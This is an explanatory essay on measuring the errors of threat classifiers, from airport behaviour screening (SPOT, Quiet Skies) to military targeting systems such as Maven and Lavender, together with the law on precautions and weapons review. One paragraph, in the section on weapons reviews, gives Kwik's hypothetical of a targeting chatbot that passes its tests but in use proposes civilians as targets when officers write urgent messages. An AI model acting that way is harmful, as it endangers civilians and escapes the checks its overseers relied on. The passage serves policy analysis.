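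Psychologists disagree about how much the stakes matter. *Behavioral Science and Security* (2012), the record of a 2011 hearing of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, quotes two of them. Paul Ekman, whose work the American airport programme cited, argued that studies of low-stakes lies had little relevance to his work or to airports. Maria Hartwig replied that research on high-stakes lies does not support the idea that liars leak signs of stress either.

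### What staged tests can still measure

Acting matters less when the classifier looks for an object. A dummy weapon in a suitcase has the same shape on an X-ray whatever its owner feels, so a scanner that misses it will probably miss a real weapon too. Staged tests can also find sensor failures that affect volunteers and attackers alike, such as a thermal camera that gives wrong readings on a hot day or a sensor that cannot measure a pulse through a coat.

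Staged tests can also check the people who review flags. A tester can slip 100 files with known answers into an analyst's normal work, some with a false flag from the software attached. If the analyst approves 70 of 80 false flags, the review removes few errors. The planted errors should resemble the real ones, because an analyst who notices a crude mistake may still miss a subtle one.

In 2012, America's Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned two tests of this kind for its behaviour detection officers. It proposed to send actors with stressful tasks through checkpoints and count how many the officers caught, and to show several officers the same video and compare their scores. The video test would help explain why officers referred passengers at very different rates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that rates ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work,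 but could not tell how much of the variation came from the officers and how much from differences between airports' passengers. The TSA was not collecting data for either test when it wrote the plan.

### The SPOT study

The officers worked for a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which by 2012 employed about 3,000 of them at 176 airports. They watched passengers in the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception, and gave points for each sign. Passengers who reached one threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a "casual conversation", and those who reached a higher threshold also met a police officer.

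SPOT's own records could not show how many threats it missed. The Department of Homeland Security's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study Final Report Volume II* (2011) notes that every record in the database concerns someone officers had stopped. To address this problem of selective labels, the department paid for a comparison at 43 airports. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers gave the same type of screening to 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen by SPOT's point system.

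The study counted a passenger as "high-risk" if police arrested him or if he carried a serious prohibited or illegal item, including fraudulent documents. *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis* (Willis, 2011) gives the rates among randomly chosen passengers. Willis, who managed the study, gave the approximate advantages at the hearing.

| Outcome | Rate among random passengers | How much more often SPOT found it |
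|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 1 in 10,000 | 50 times |
| Fraudulent documents | 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 times |
| Serious prohibited or illegal item | 1 in 750 | 4.5 times |
| Any of these | 1 in 750 | 9 times |

The TSA wrote that the results showed "a scientifically valid basis" for the programme. But a system can do better than random selection and still have low precision. Willis told the committee that SPOT selected 86 other passengers for every high-risk passenger it found, while random selection picked 794. SPOT's precision was therefore about 1.1 per cent, compared with 0.13 per cent for random selection.

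The random sample also makes it possible to estimate the miss rate, which the department did not emphasise. The share of high-risk passengers a programme catches equals its advantage over chance multiplied by the share of all passengers it selects. SPOT recorded at most 99,000 referrals in any year up to 2010, while about 650 million passengers a year went through checkpoints at SPOT airports in 2011 and 2012. At those rates it selected about 0.015 per cent of passengers:

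9 × 0.015% = 0.14%

SPOT was nine times better than chance at identifying high-risk passengers, as the study defined them, but it would still have missed more than 99.8 per cent of them. This figure is rough because the 43 airports may not have been typical and ordinary screening would catch some of the same people. Officers also did not cover every checkpoint, so many of the misses were due to staffing rather than the points system.

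### What GAO found wrong with the comparison

Using arrests as a measure inflated SPOT's advantage over random selection. Passengers chosen for their behaviour started the extra screening with enough points to be stopped, while most randomly chosen passengers started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police for behaviour alone, so SPOT passengers were much more likely to meet the police, and only the police could arrest them.

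The reasons for arrest also differed. Every randomly chosen passenger police arrested had a fraudulent document or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most arrests of SPOT passengers were for something else, such as an outstanding warrant or public drunkenness. Some randomly chosen passengers may have had warrants too, but few in that group met an officer who could check.

This probably explains why the combined advantage was nine times when the advantage for items was only four and a half. About half of SPOT's apparent successes must have been arrests of people who carried nothing on the list. The arrest figure is also based on few cases, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 implies about seven arrests among the randomly selected passengers. Allowing only for chance, the true advantage in arrests could be anywhere from about 25 to 125 times.

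GAO also criticised how the officers carried out the study. They knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. If they found only half of the contraband those passengers carried, the real advantage for finding items would be a little over two times, not four and a half. At one airport, officers called out numbers that felt random, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The department's contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check the officers' work, and nine of those visits came in the last two months of the study.

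The random checks were also more concentrated in summer than the SPOT referrals, because the TSA added 18 airports in July 2010 when the random sample turned out to be too small. As a result, 61 per cent of the random checks took place between July and September, compared with 33 per cent of the SPOT referrals. If summer travellers carry less contraband than others, this would exaggerate SPOT's advantage. Some airports also left certain low-risk passengers out of the random group, which would have had the opposite effect by making that group look more dangerous.

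The department rejected the recommendation to limit funding. It said that the flaws did not bias the results enough to change the conclusion, that an outside panel agreed, and that GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's method and got similar results, and that the panel had seen neither the data nor the final report. In its letter, the department did not address the most damaging criticism, the unequal chance of meeting the police.

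The department had a better case on GAO's finding that 20 of SPOT's 41 behavioural signs were more common among stopped passengers who turned out to be low-risk. This may partly be an effect of selection. Passengers get into the database by collecting enough points, so someone without one sign must have shown others. A weak sign can therefore appear to indicate lower risk among the people stopped even if it indicates slightly higher risk among all travellers. The random sample avoids this problem but was too small to settle the question, since only about 8 per cent of those passengers showed any sign.

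### Smugglers in place of terrorists

Even a perfect version of the study would have measured only how well SPOT found contraband and people the police wanted. Willis explained that too few terrorists travel through airports for a statistical comparison, and that terrorists and criminals share some behaviours, such as hiding their identity and smuggling dangerous materials.

Drug couriers may be a reasonable stand-in for bombers if the officers detect fear of discovery, because both have something to hide. But nobody has shown that the two behave alike in a queue. GAO cites a 2008 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, that criticised studies for counting the capture of drug smugglers as success in identifying terrorists. Two years later, GAO cited a National Academy of Sciences report that found no scientific support for inferring terrorist intent from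 behaviour. In its own plan, the TSA said it did not expect to measure precisely the link between its recorded outcomes and real terrorists.

Later records do not supply the missing labels. At 49 airports in 2011 and 2012, SPOT produced about 61,000 referrals and 365 arrests. The database listed six possible reasons for an arrest, including drugs, warrants and undeclared currency, but terrorism was not one of them. When SPOT led to a terrorism investigation, TSA officials seldom learned the outcome. By 2017 the programme had cost at least $1.5 billion, according to the ACLU's *Bad Trip* (2017).

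### Checking only the people who are flagged

European police units compare airline passengers' booking records with databases and with profiles of suspicious travel. EU law requires a person to review each match before anyone acts on it. The EU Court of Justice noted in its 2022 judgment that reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five in six flagged people had been wrongly identified.

The figure is valuable because it covers a working system and the reviewers were not trying to make the software look bad. Precision may be lower than the 17 per cent it implies, because a reviewer can confirm that a passenger is the person named in a police database without establishing that he is a terrorist or a serious criminal. The reviewers checked only the 0.59 per cent of passengers whom the software flagged, so the miss rate is unknown, as it was for Lavender.

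Quiet Skies, an American programme, used travel patterns and other rules to select passengers who were not on any terrorist watchlist. Air marshals then followed some of them through airports and onto flights, noting whether they slept, sweated or used the toilet. The Boston Globe revealed the programme in 2018 and reported that marshals had watched about 5,000 Americans over several months without finding anyone who needed further scrutiny. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the Transportation Security Administration had no adequate measures of whether the programme worked.

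Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025, saying that it cost $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack. That record is a reason to question the cost, but it is weak evidence about accuracy, because even a perfect classifier would stop no attacks if no attacker flew. The 5,000 uneventful observations are slightly better evidence, and suggest that precision was very low, provided that a marshal could recognise a threat by watching someone on a plane. The TSA never had marshals watch a random group for comparison, so it could not tell whether flagged passengers behaved differently from others.

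### How many random checks are enough?

A random check of unflagged people can fill the gap, but it needs a large sample if threats are rare. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a group are threats. The chance of checking *n* of them at random and finding no threats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

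If 300 checks find no threats, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of threats is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 checks that find none. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of checks.

| Clean checks | Highest plausible rate | Highest plausible number among a million people |
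|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Measuring the rate of threats takes more random checks than showing that the rate is low. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 people will contain about three threats, which is too few for a useful estimate. Estimating the rate to within about 20 per cent requires finding roughly 100 threats, which would take about a million checks.

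A modest audit would establish little about the miss rate in the European passenger data. Of every million passengers, the software flags 5,900, of whom at most about 980 are correct matches. If reviewers checked 3,000 of the unflagged passengers and found no threats, then by the rule there could still be 990 missed threats among the rest. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 50 per cent.

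Random checks would need an enormous sample to measure how many passengers are terrorists. If none of the 71,589 random passengers in the SPOT study was a terrorist, the rate of terrorists among passengers was probably below 1 in 24,000. Over 1.3 billion journeys, that limit would still allow up to 54,000 journeys by terrorists. Nobody believes the true number is anywhere near this, but that is because attacks are rare, not because of the random checks.

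The rule also assumes that a check always gives the right answer. A bag search for guns comes fairly close, but an analyst's reading of a file does not. If 1 in 10,000 people is a threat and analysts wrongly call 1 in 100 innocent people a threat, a random sample of 30,000 will produce about three real threats and 300 false ones, so the audit would mainly measure the analysts' errors. Investigating every apparent threat more thoroughly would remove most of the false ones, but it would not find threats the analysts had overlooked.

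### A sound audit

Checking everyone with equal probability wastes most of the effort on people who are almost certainly harmless. A better audit samples people above and below the classifier's threshold at different rates, then corrects for the difference in rates. In the following example, a classifier flags 2,000 people out of a million.

| Group | People | Checked at random | Threats found | Weight | Estimated threats |
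|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Just below the threshold | 18,000 | 6,000 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Far below the threshold | 980,000 | 19,600 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

Each person's weight is one divided by their chance of being checked, so each threat found far below the threshold represents 50 people. Precision is 100 / 1,000, or 10 per cent. The estimated miss rate is 190 / 390, or 49 per cent. Without the weights, the tester would count 32 misses among 132 threats and report a miss rate of 24 per cent.

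Most of the uncertainty comes from the two threats found in the lowest group. Another random sample might easily have contained none or seven, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. Even if the reviewers had found none, there could still be as many as 150 threats in that group, by the rule of three.

The SPOT study shows how such a design can go wrong. A computer should draw the sample, because officers asked to choose at random tend to use their judgment. Flagged and unflagged cases should reach reviewers in one mixed queue, with the scores hidden, and every case should get the same checks, including any check for warrants. The agency should save each score before the investigation starts. SPOT officers added up points in their heads and usually entered them at the end of the shift, when they already knew what the search had found.

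*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can make better use of a small random sample if the agency also has a model's predictions for everyone. The tester averages the predictions over the whole population and then corrects that average using the model's mean error in the sample.

Suppose a model predicts that 5 per cent of 100,000 people belong to a group. Investigators check 2,000 of them at random. The model's average prediction for this sample is 5.2 per cent, but only 3.1 per cent are members, so the model overestimates membership by 2.1 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the population is 5 − 2.1 = 2.9 per cent.

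The estimate is sound even if the model is bad, because the random sample measures the model's error. A good model makes the estimate more precise than the 2,000 checks alone would. This gain is likely to be small for very rare threats, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few threats the model fails to predict. The method cannot correct for wrong labels or for a sample that officers chose themselves.

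### Whom may an agency check at random?

Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects. An average SPOT referral took 13 minutes, so 30,000 checks would take 6,500 hours, and a million would take over 200,000. Passengers at an airport have already agreed to some screening, and random selection at least spreads the burden without regard to race or appearance. It is much harder to justify stopping people at random in the street, or searching their homes, to improve an estimate of a system's accuracy.

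Reviewing files is less intrusive than searching people, but it still means reading about the travel or phone calls of people who have done nothing. It can also put them in danger. If a military reviews 30,000 random civilians and wrongly labels 300 of them as militants, those 300 could be attacked unless their names are kept off target lists. The auditors could keep their results from the targeting staff, but they would then have to decide what to do if they found a real attacker.

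A force may not attack people at random to find out who they were, but it can check a random sample of names on its target list more thoroughly before any attack. This would estimate precision and might save some of the people wrongly listed. The force can also send investigators to a random sample of past strikes, not only to those that drew complaints. This would give a fairer estimate of how many of the dead were civilians, at least where investigators can reach the site and identify the bodies. It would not show how many fighters the force failed to identify, because the sample would include only people it had already attacked.

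## What testing does the law require, and what records would it need?

A force can estimate how many names on its target list are wrong by checking a random sample of them. No treaty expressly requires this check. The closest rule is Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

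"Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, an army must run a check if the civilian lives it would save outweigh the military burden, and may skip it otherwise. Most rules of war do not allow this kind of weighing. The ban on deliberately bombing civilians, for example, applies even when sparing them would put the army at a disadvantage.

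Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then cite it to justify skipping a check. If software proposes names faster than officers can verify them, the army has to slow down or add officers. Shoker and Dorsey point out in *Testing the Limits* that better technology may also make more checks feasible. A well-equipped army may therefore have to meet a higher standard than a poor one.

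### Measuring errors as a precaution

Wolf argues that the first precaution with a targeting system is to find out its false positive rate, by which Wolf usually means the share of flagged people who are not lawful targets. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful even if refraining would bring a military disadvantage. No treaty sets a maximum rate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make an autonomous weapon system (AWS) indiscriminate, and finds wide disagreement.

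At lower error rates, the figure shows how much a further precaution would achieve. Halving the errors on a list of 1,000 names spares 100 people if 20 per cent of the names are wrong, but only five if 1 per cent are. An army might have to accept a week's delay to spare 100 people but not to spare five.

The same reasoning applies to the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold would remove 10,000 names from a list. Analysts investigate 200 of those names, chosen at random, and find that 100 belong to members of the armed group. The stricter threshold would therefore spare about 5,000 people who are not members but miss about 5,000 who are. A commander can weigh these numbers without knowing the system's overall miss rate.

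It is less clear what follows if an army cannot establish the error rate. Since the duty covers only what is feasible, the army could say that measurement was impossible and use the system anyway. Human Rights Watch argues instead that using a system whose effects nobody can anticipate breaks the law, because the duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm presuppose that the attacker can foresee how the system will perform.

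Applied strictly, that argument would rule out more than software, since the CIA has published no error rate for the behavioural patterns behind its signature strikes, and few armies could give one for their analysts. But the permissive reading gives armies a reason not to test, because an army that never tested its system would have fewer obligations than one that tested it and found that 20 per cent of the names were wrong.

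How the army should respond depends on why the rate is unknown. If nobody has tried to measure it, the army has a weak excuse for not knowing. Investigating 300 names for eight hours each would take 30 analysts ten working days, which is little effort for a list of 37,000. If lawyers disagree about who counts as a combatant, the army can calculate precision under each definition and plan on the lowest figure, in keeping with the presumption of civilian status. But if the label is whether a man would have attacked in the future, no investigation can establish that once he is dead. The army would then do better to target people for something it can check, such as their present role in an armed group.

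### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, notes that few states seem to carry out such reviews and that few disclose how.

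Lawyers dispute whether the article covers decision-support systems. Lavender does not fire weapons, and an officer approves each name, so it is arguably not a means or method of warfare. But according to an analysis Bo cites, such systems work much like autonomous weapons until the moment of attack, since both match sensor data against a stored profile of a target. Their makers could also remove the human approval later, and the difference is even smaller when approval takes 20 seconds. Kwik assumes that reviews should cover decision-support systems but does not try to settle the question.

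The dispute matters because only Article 36 requires an assessment before the army adopts the tool. Article 57 governs each attack, whatever tools the army uses.

Kwik writes that the review is commonly seen as a single check shortly before a weapon is adopted, but some states, such as Britain and Belgium, also review weapons earlier in development. A 2023 American directive on autonomous weapons requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Kwik uses a hypothetical chatbot that advises officers on targets to show what such a rule can miss. The chatbot passes its tests, but in use, officers under pressure write urgent messages, which it treats as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and it proposes civilians as targets. Neither the software nor its surroundings have changed, so the rule doesn't require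 a new review, even though the army has learned something that might have led it to reject the system.

Kwik recommends reviews that continue after deployment, collect results without waiting for complaints, and allow a state to withdraw approval immediately. This proposal is not existing law. Human Rights Watch accepts that armies should learn from experience but objects to replacing earlier testing with battlefield use. Threat classifiers need testing both before and during use, because signs such as frequent phone changes may stop indicating a threat once a war begins.

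### Should the comparison be with people?

Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to make more mistakes than people. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose argument Bo summarises, expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, because cognitive biases and negative emotions affect soldiers' judgment. If analysts working alone are right about 80 per cent of the people they list and a classifier is right about 90 per cent of those it lists, an army that rejects the classifier because it is imperfect may kill more civilians.

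Bo replies that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no benchmark for the software. A software accuracy figure also comes from a particular sample and may not hold in the next war. More fundamentally, Bo argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate, because people choose the training labels and features, and the software then influences what an officer decides. If Lavender lists a man because he bought a militant's old phone, and an officer approves the name in 20 seconds, the mistake is partly the software's and partly the officer's.

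The lack of statistics for the comparison is a reason to collect them. The point about joint errors is stronger, but comparing whole procedures can address it. An army could give the same 500 files to two teams, one with the software and one without, and then thoroughly investigate everyone either team listed. It would need to calculate each team's precision and also count the people each wrongly listed, since the team with the software might list many more names.

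Official comparisons have tended to concern output, but a team can produce more targets without making fewer mistakes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) relays a claim by Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

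### American testing in 2026

The Pentagon now depends heavily on the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Shoker and Dorsey write that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, and that decision-support systems helped generate and rank those targets.

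They argue that nobody has tested such systems adequately for this use. The companies that make language models mostly compare them with competitors' models in controlled conditions, and their safety tests don't cover international law or military decision support. A relevant test would include the officers, data, interface and pace of work as well as the model. It would also have to match the place where the system is used. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, but doesn't specify which measure of accuracy it means.

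The Pentagon requires legal review of autonomous weapons but has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article describes two strikes on people who had been loading water jugs into cars. One, in Kabul in 2021, killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, and the other, in southern Lebanon in 2023, killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters. The article suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged the jugs, but presents no evidence that it did.

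Testers could check for this error by showing the software staged videos of people loading water, tools and furniture, and counting how many it flags. Just Security proposes a similar pass-or-fail test for vehicles and buildings that carry protected emblems such as the red cross. It also recommends that commanders confirm, before deployment, that testers have validated the system for local conditions.

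The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, evaluates major weapons independently of the people who buy them. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains no chapter on Maven. For the systems it did evaluate, the office judged testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 cases, partly because the military had fielded some systems before their operational tests.

One official evaluation of Maven exists. *Project Announcement* (2024), from the Pentagon's office of inspector general (Department of Defense OIG), states that inspectors from the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) would assess how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its intelligence work and fielded it. That aim does not necessarily include measuring errors. The inspectors finished in February 2026, but their report is classified, and the OIG offers no redacted version. The public entry for Department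 of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists one recommendation, which is also classified and still open.

The Pentagon has cut the number of staff who might discover errors after a strike. Defense One (2026) reports that its civilian protection programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen before the war with Iran. The inspector general found that the cuts may violate federal law, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). An inspector general's report also says the military stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) reports that the commander of the Iran war had said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and notes that such a database could have helped.

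The Pentagon has also used AI for this work. It says an assistant called AskSage cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away, according to his family, and died in the blast. His brother Anmar identified his remains.

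Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. "We’ve been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. In January 2025 the Pentagon sent the family a condolence letter that did not explain the circumstances of the strike. In a review released that summer, the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from the attacks, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. His brother told Airwars that the American military had not compensated the family.

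Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first said a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication" that anyone used AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

These answers are hard to reconcile, because if the military cannot tell whether the strike was one of those Moore described, it has little basis for ruling out AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. A typical investigation would therefore probably have found no indication of AI even if Maven had proposed the car as a target. A record may exist that the spokesperson could not match to the strike.

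Al-Rawi's death also does not show that Maven made a mistake. The car may have been a lawful target and al-Rawi a bystander, in which case any error was in the estimate of who was nearby. Or Maven may have correctly detected a car that an analyst wrongly linked to a militia. An investigator would need to know what the software had proposed and what people had added.

### What an evaluator needs on file

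Neither Article 36 nor Article 57 mentions record-keeping, but an army can hardly show that it took every feasible precaution without records. For each person or object that a system proposes, an evaluator would need the following:

| Record | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether software proposed the target, and which version | To link an error to the system that made it, since an old test may describe a different version |
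| Score and threshold | To estimate precision near the threshold and the effect of moving it |
| Definition in force | To tell a wrong classification from a change in who counts as a target |
| Reviewer's evidence, decision and time taken | To see whether the review was independent of the software |
| Later findings, with their date and source | To learn whether the classification was right |

The agency should save everything before the attack, except the findings that come later, so that nobody can adjust a score to fit the result. It should also record where each piece of the reviewer's evidence came from, because three reports based on one intercept count as one source.

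It also has to keep the names that reviewers reject. Suppose software proposes 1,000 people, and reviewers approve 800 and reject 200. Inspectors later investigate a random sample from each group and find that 10 per cent of the approved people and 60 per cent of the rejected people were not members of the armed group.

| | Members | Not members |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 80 |
| Rejected | 80 | 120 |

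The reviewers caught 120 of the software's 200 errors, or 60 per cent, and wrongly rejected 80 of the 800 members, or 10 per cent. This raised precision from 80 to 90 per cent. If the army had deleted the rejected names, inspectors could still measure the final precision, but could not tell whether the reviewers had improved it.

In al-Rawi's case, a log of this kind would show whether Maven had proposed the car, what label it had given and what else the officers had seen. Someone would still have to investigate who owned the car and why it was there, so the staff cuts matter as much as the missing log.

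### European rules for police and armies

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has barred police from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

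The ban depends on the type of evidence, not on accuracy. It would apply to a profile that was right 95 per cent of the time, but might not apply to a much less accurate system that also used other evidence, so the word "solely" leaves room for dispute. Forecasts about places, such as Geolitica's, generally fall outside the ban because they are not assessments of individuals.

The act treats many other police and border systems as high-risk, including lie detectors for migrants. Separate rules, which take effect later, require suppliers to state how accurate these systems are and to build in automatic logs. These rules would provide some of the records that armies lack. But suppliers still have to choose what to measure accuracy against, and a score based on past arrests would have the same flaws as in predictive policing.

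The act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could operate a system like Lavender without breaking the act, although the law of war would still apply. If police used the same system as soldiers, the act would cover the police use.

### Inspecting secret systems

Agencies have good reason to hide some details. For example, a militant who learns that changing phones raises his score will stop doing it. Publishing the system's precision reveals much less. Publishing the miss rate is riskier, because an armed group could learn from it how many of its members had escaped notice. An agency could publish the precision, the sample size, the date and the definition of a target, and show the features and the miss rate only to inspectors with security clearance.

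The United States already has such inspectors. The Department of War OIG cites its legal right of access to the people and materials it needs in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), which announces a check on open recommendations about AI, including the one on Maven. The office could draw a random sample from a target list and have each name investigated. However, access does not guarantee publication, as the classified Maven report shows, and the inspectors work within the department they inspect. GAO is more independent because it reports to Congress, and its audit of airport behaviour screening exposed flaws that the Department of Homeland Security disputed.

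Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards in place, including traceability. Shoker and Dorsey would require proof before deployment that a system can operate within the law. Either requirement would protect civilians from untested software, but an army might respond by returning to human methods that are also untested. Audits should therefore also cover lists that analysts compile by hand.

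Just Security proposes a smaller step: Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms played a part in harming civilians, and if so which ones and when, even if they only supported a human decision. The Pentagon would not have to reveal how the algorithms work, but it would have had to say whether one played a part in the al-Rawi case.

The military could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log to show that nobody had rewritten the records after a strike. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing even one entry would produce a different code. Publishing the code would reveal nothing about the targets, but an inspector could use it years later to check that the log was the original.
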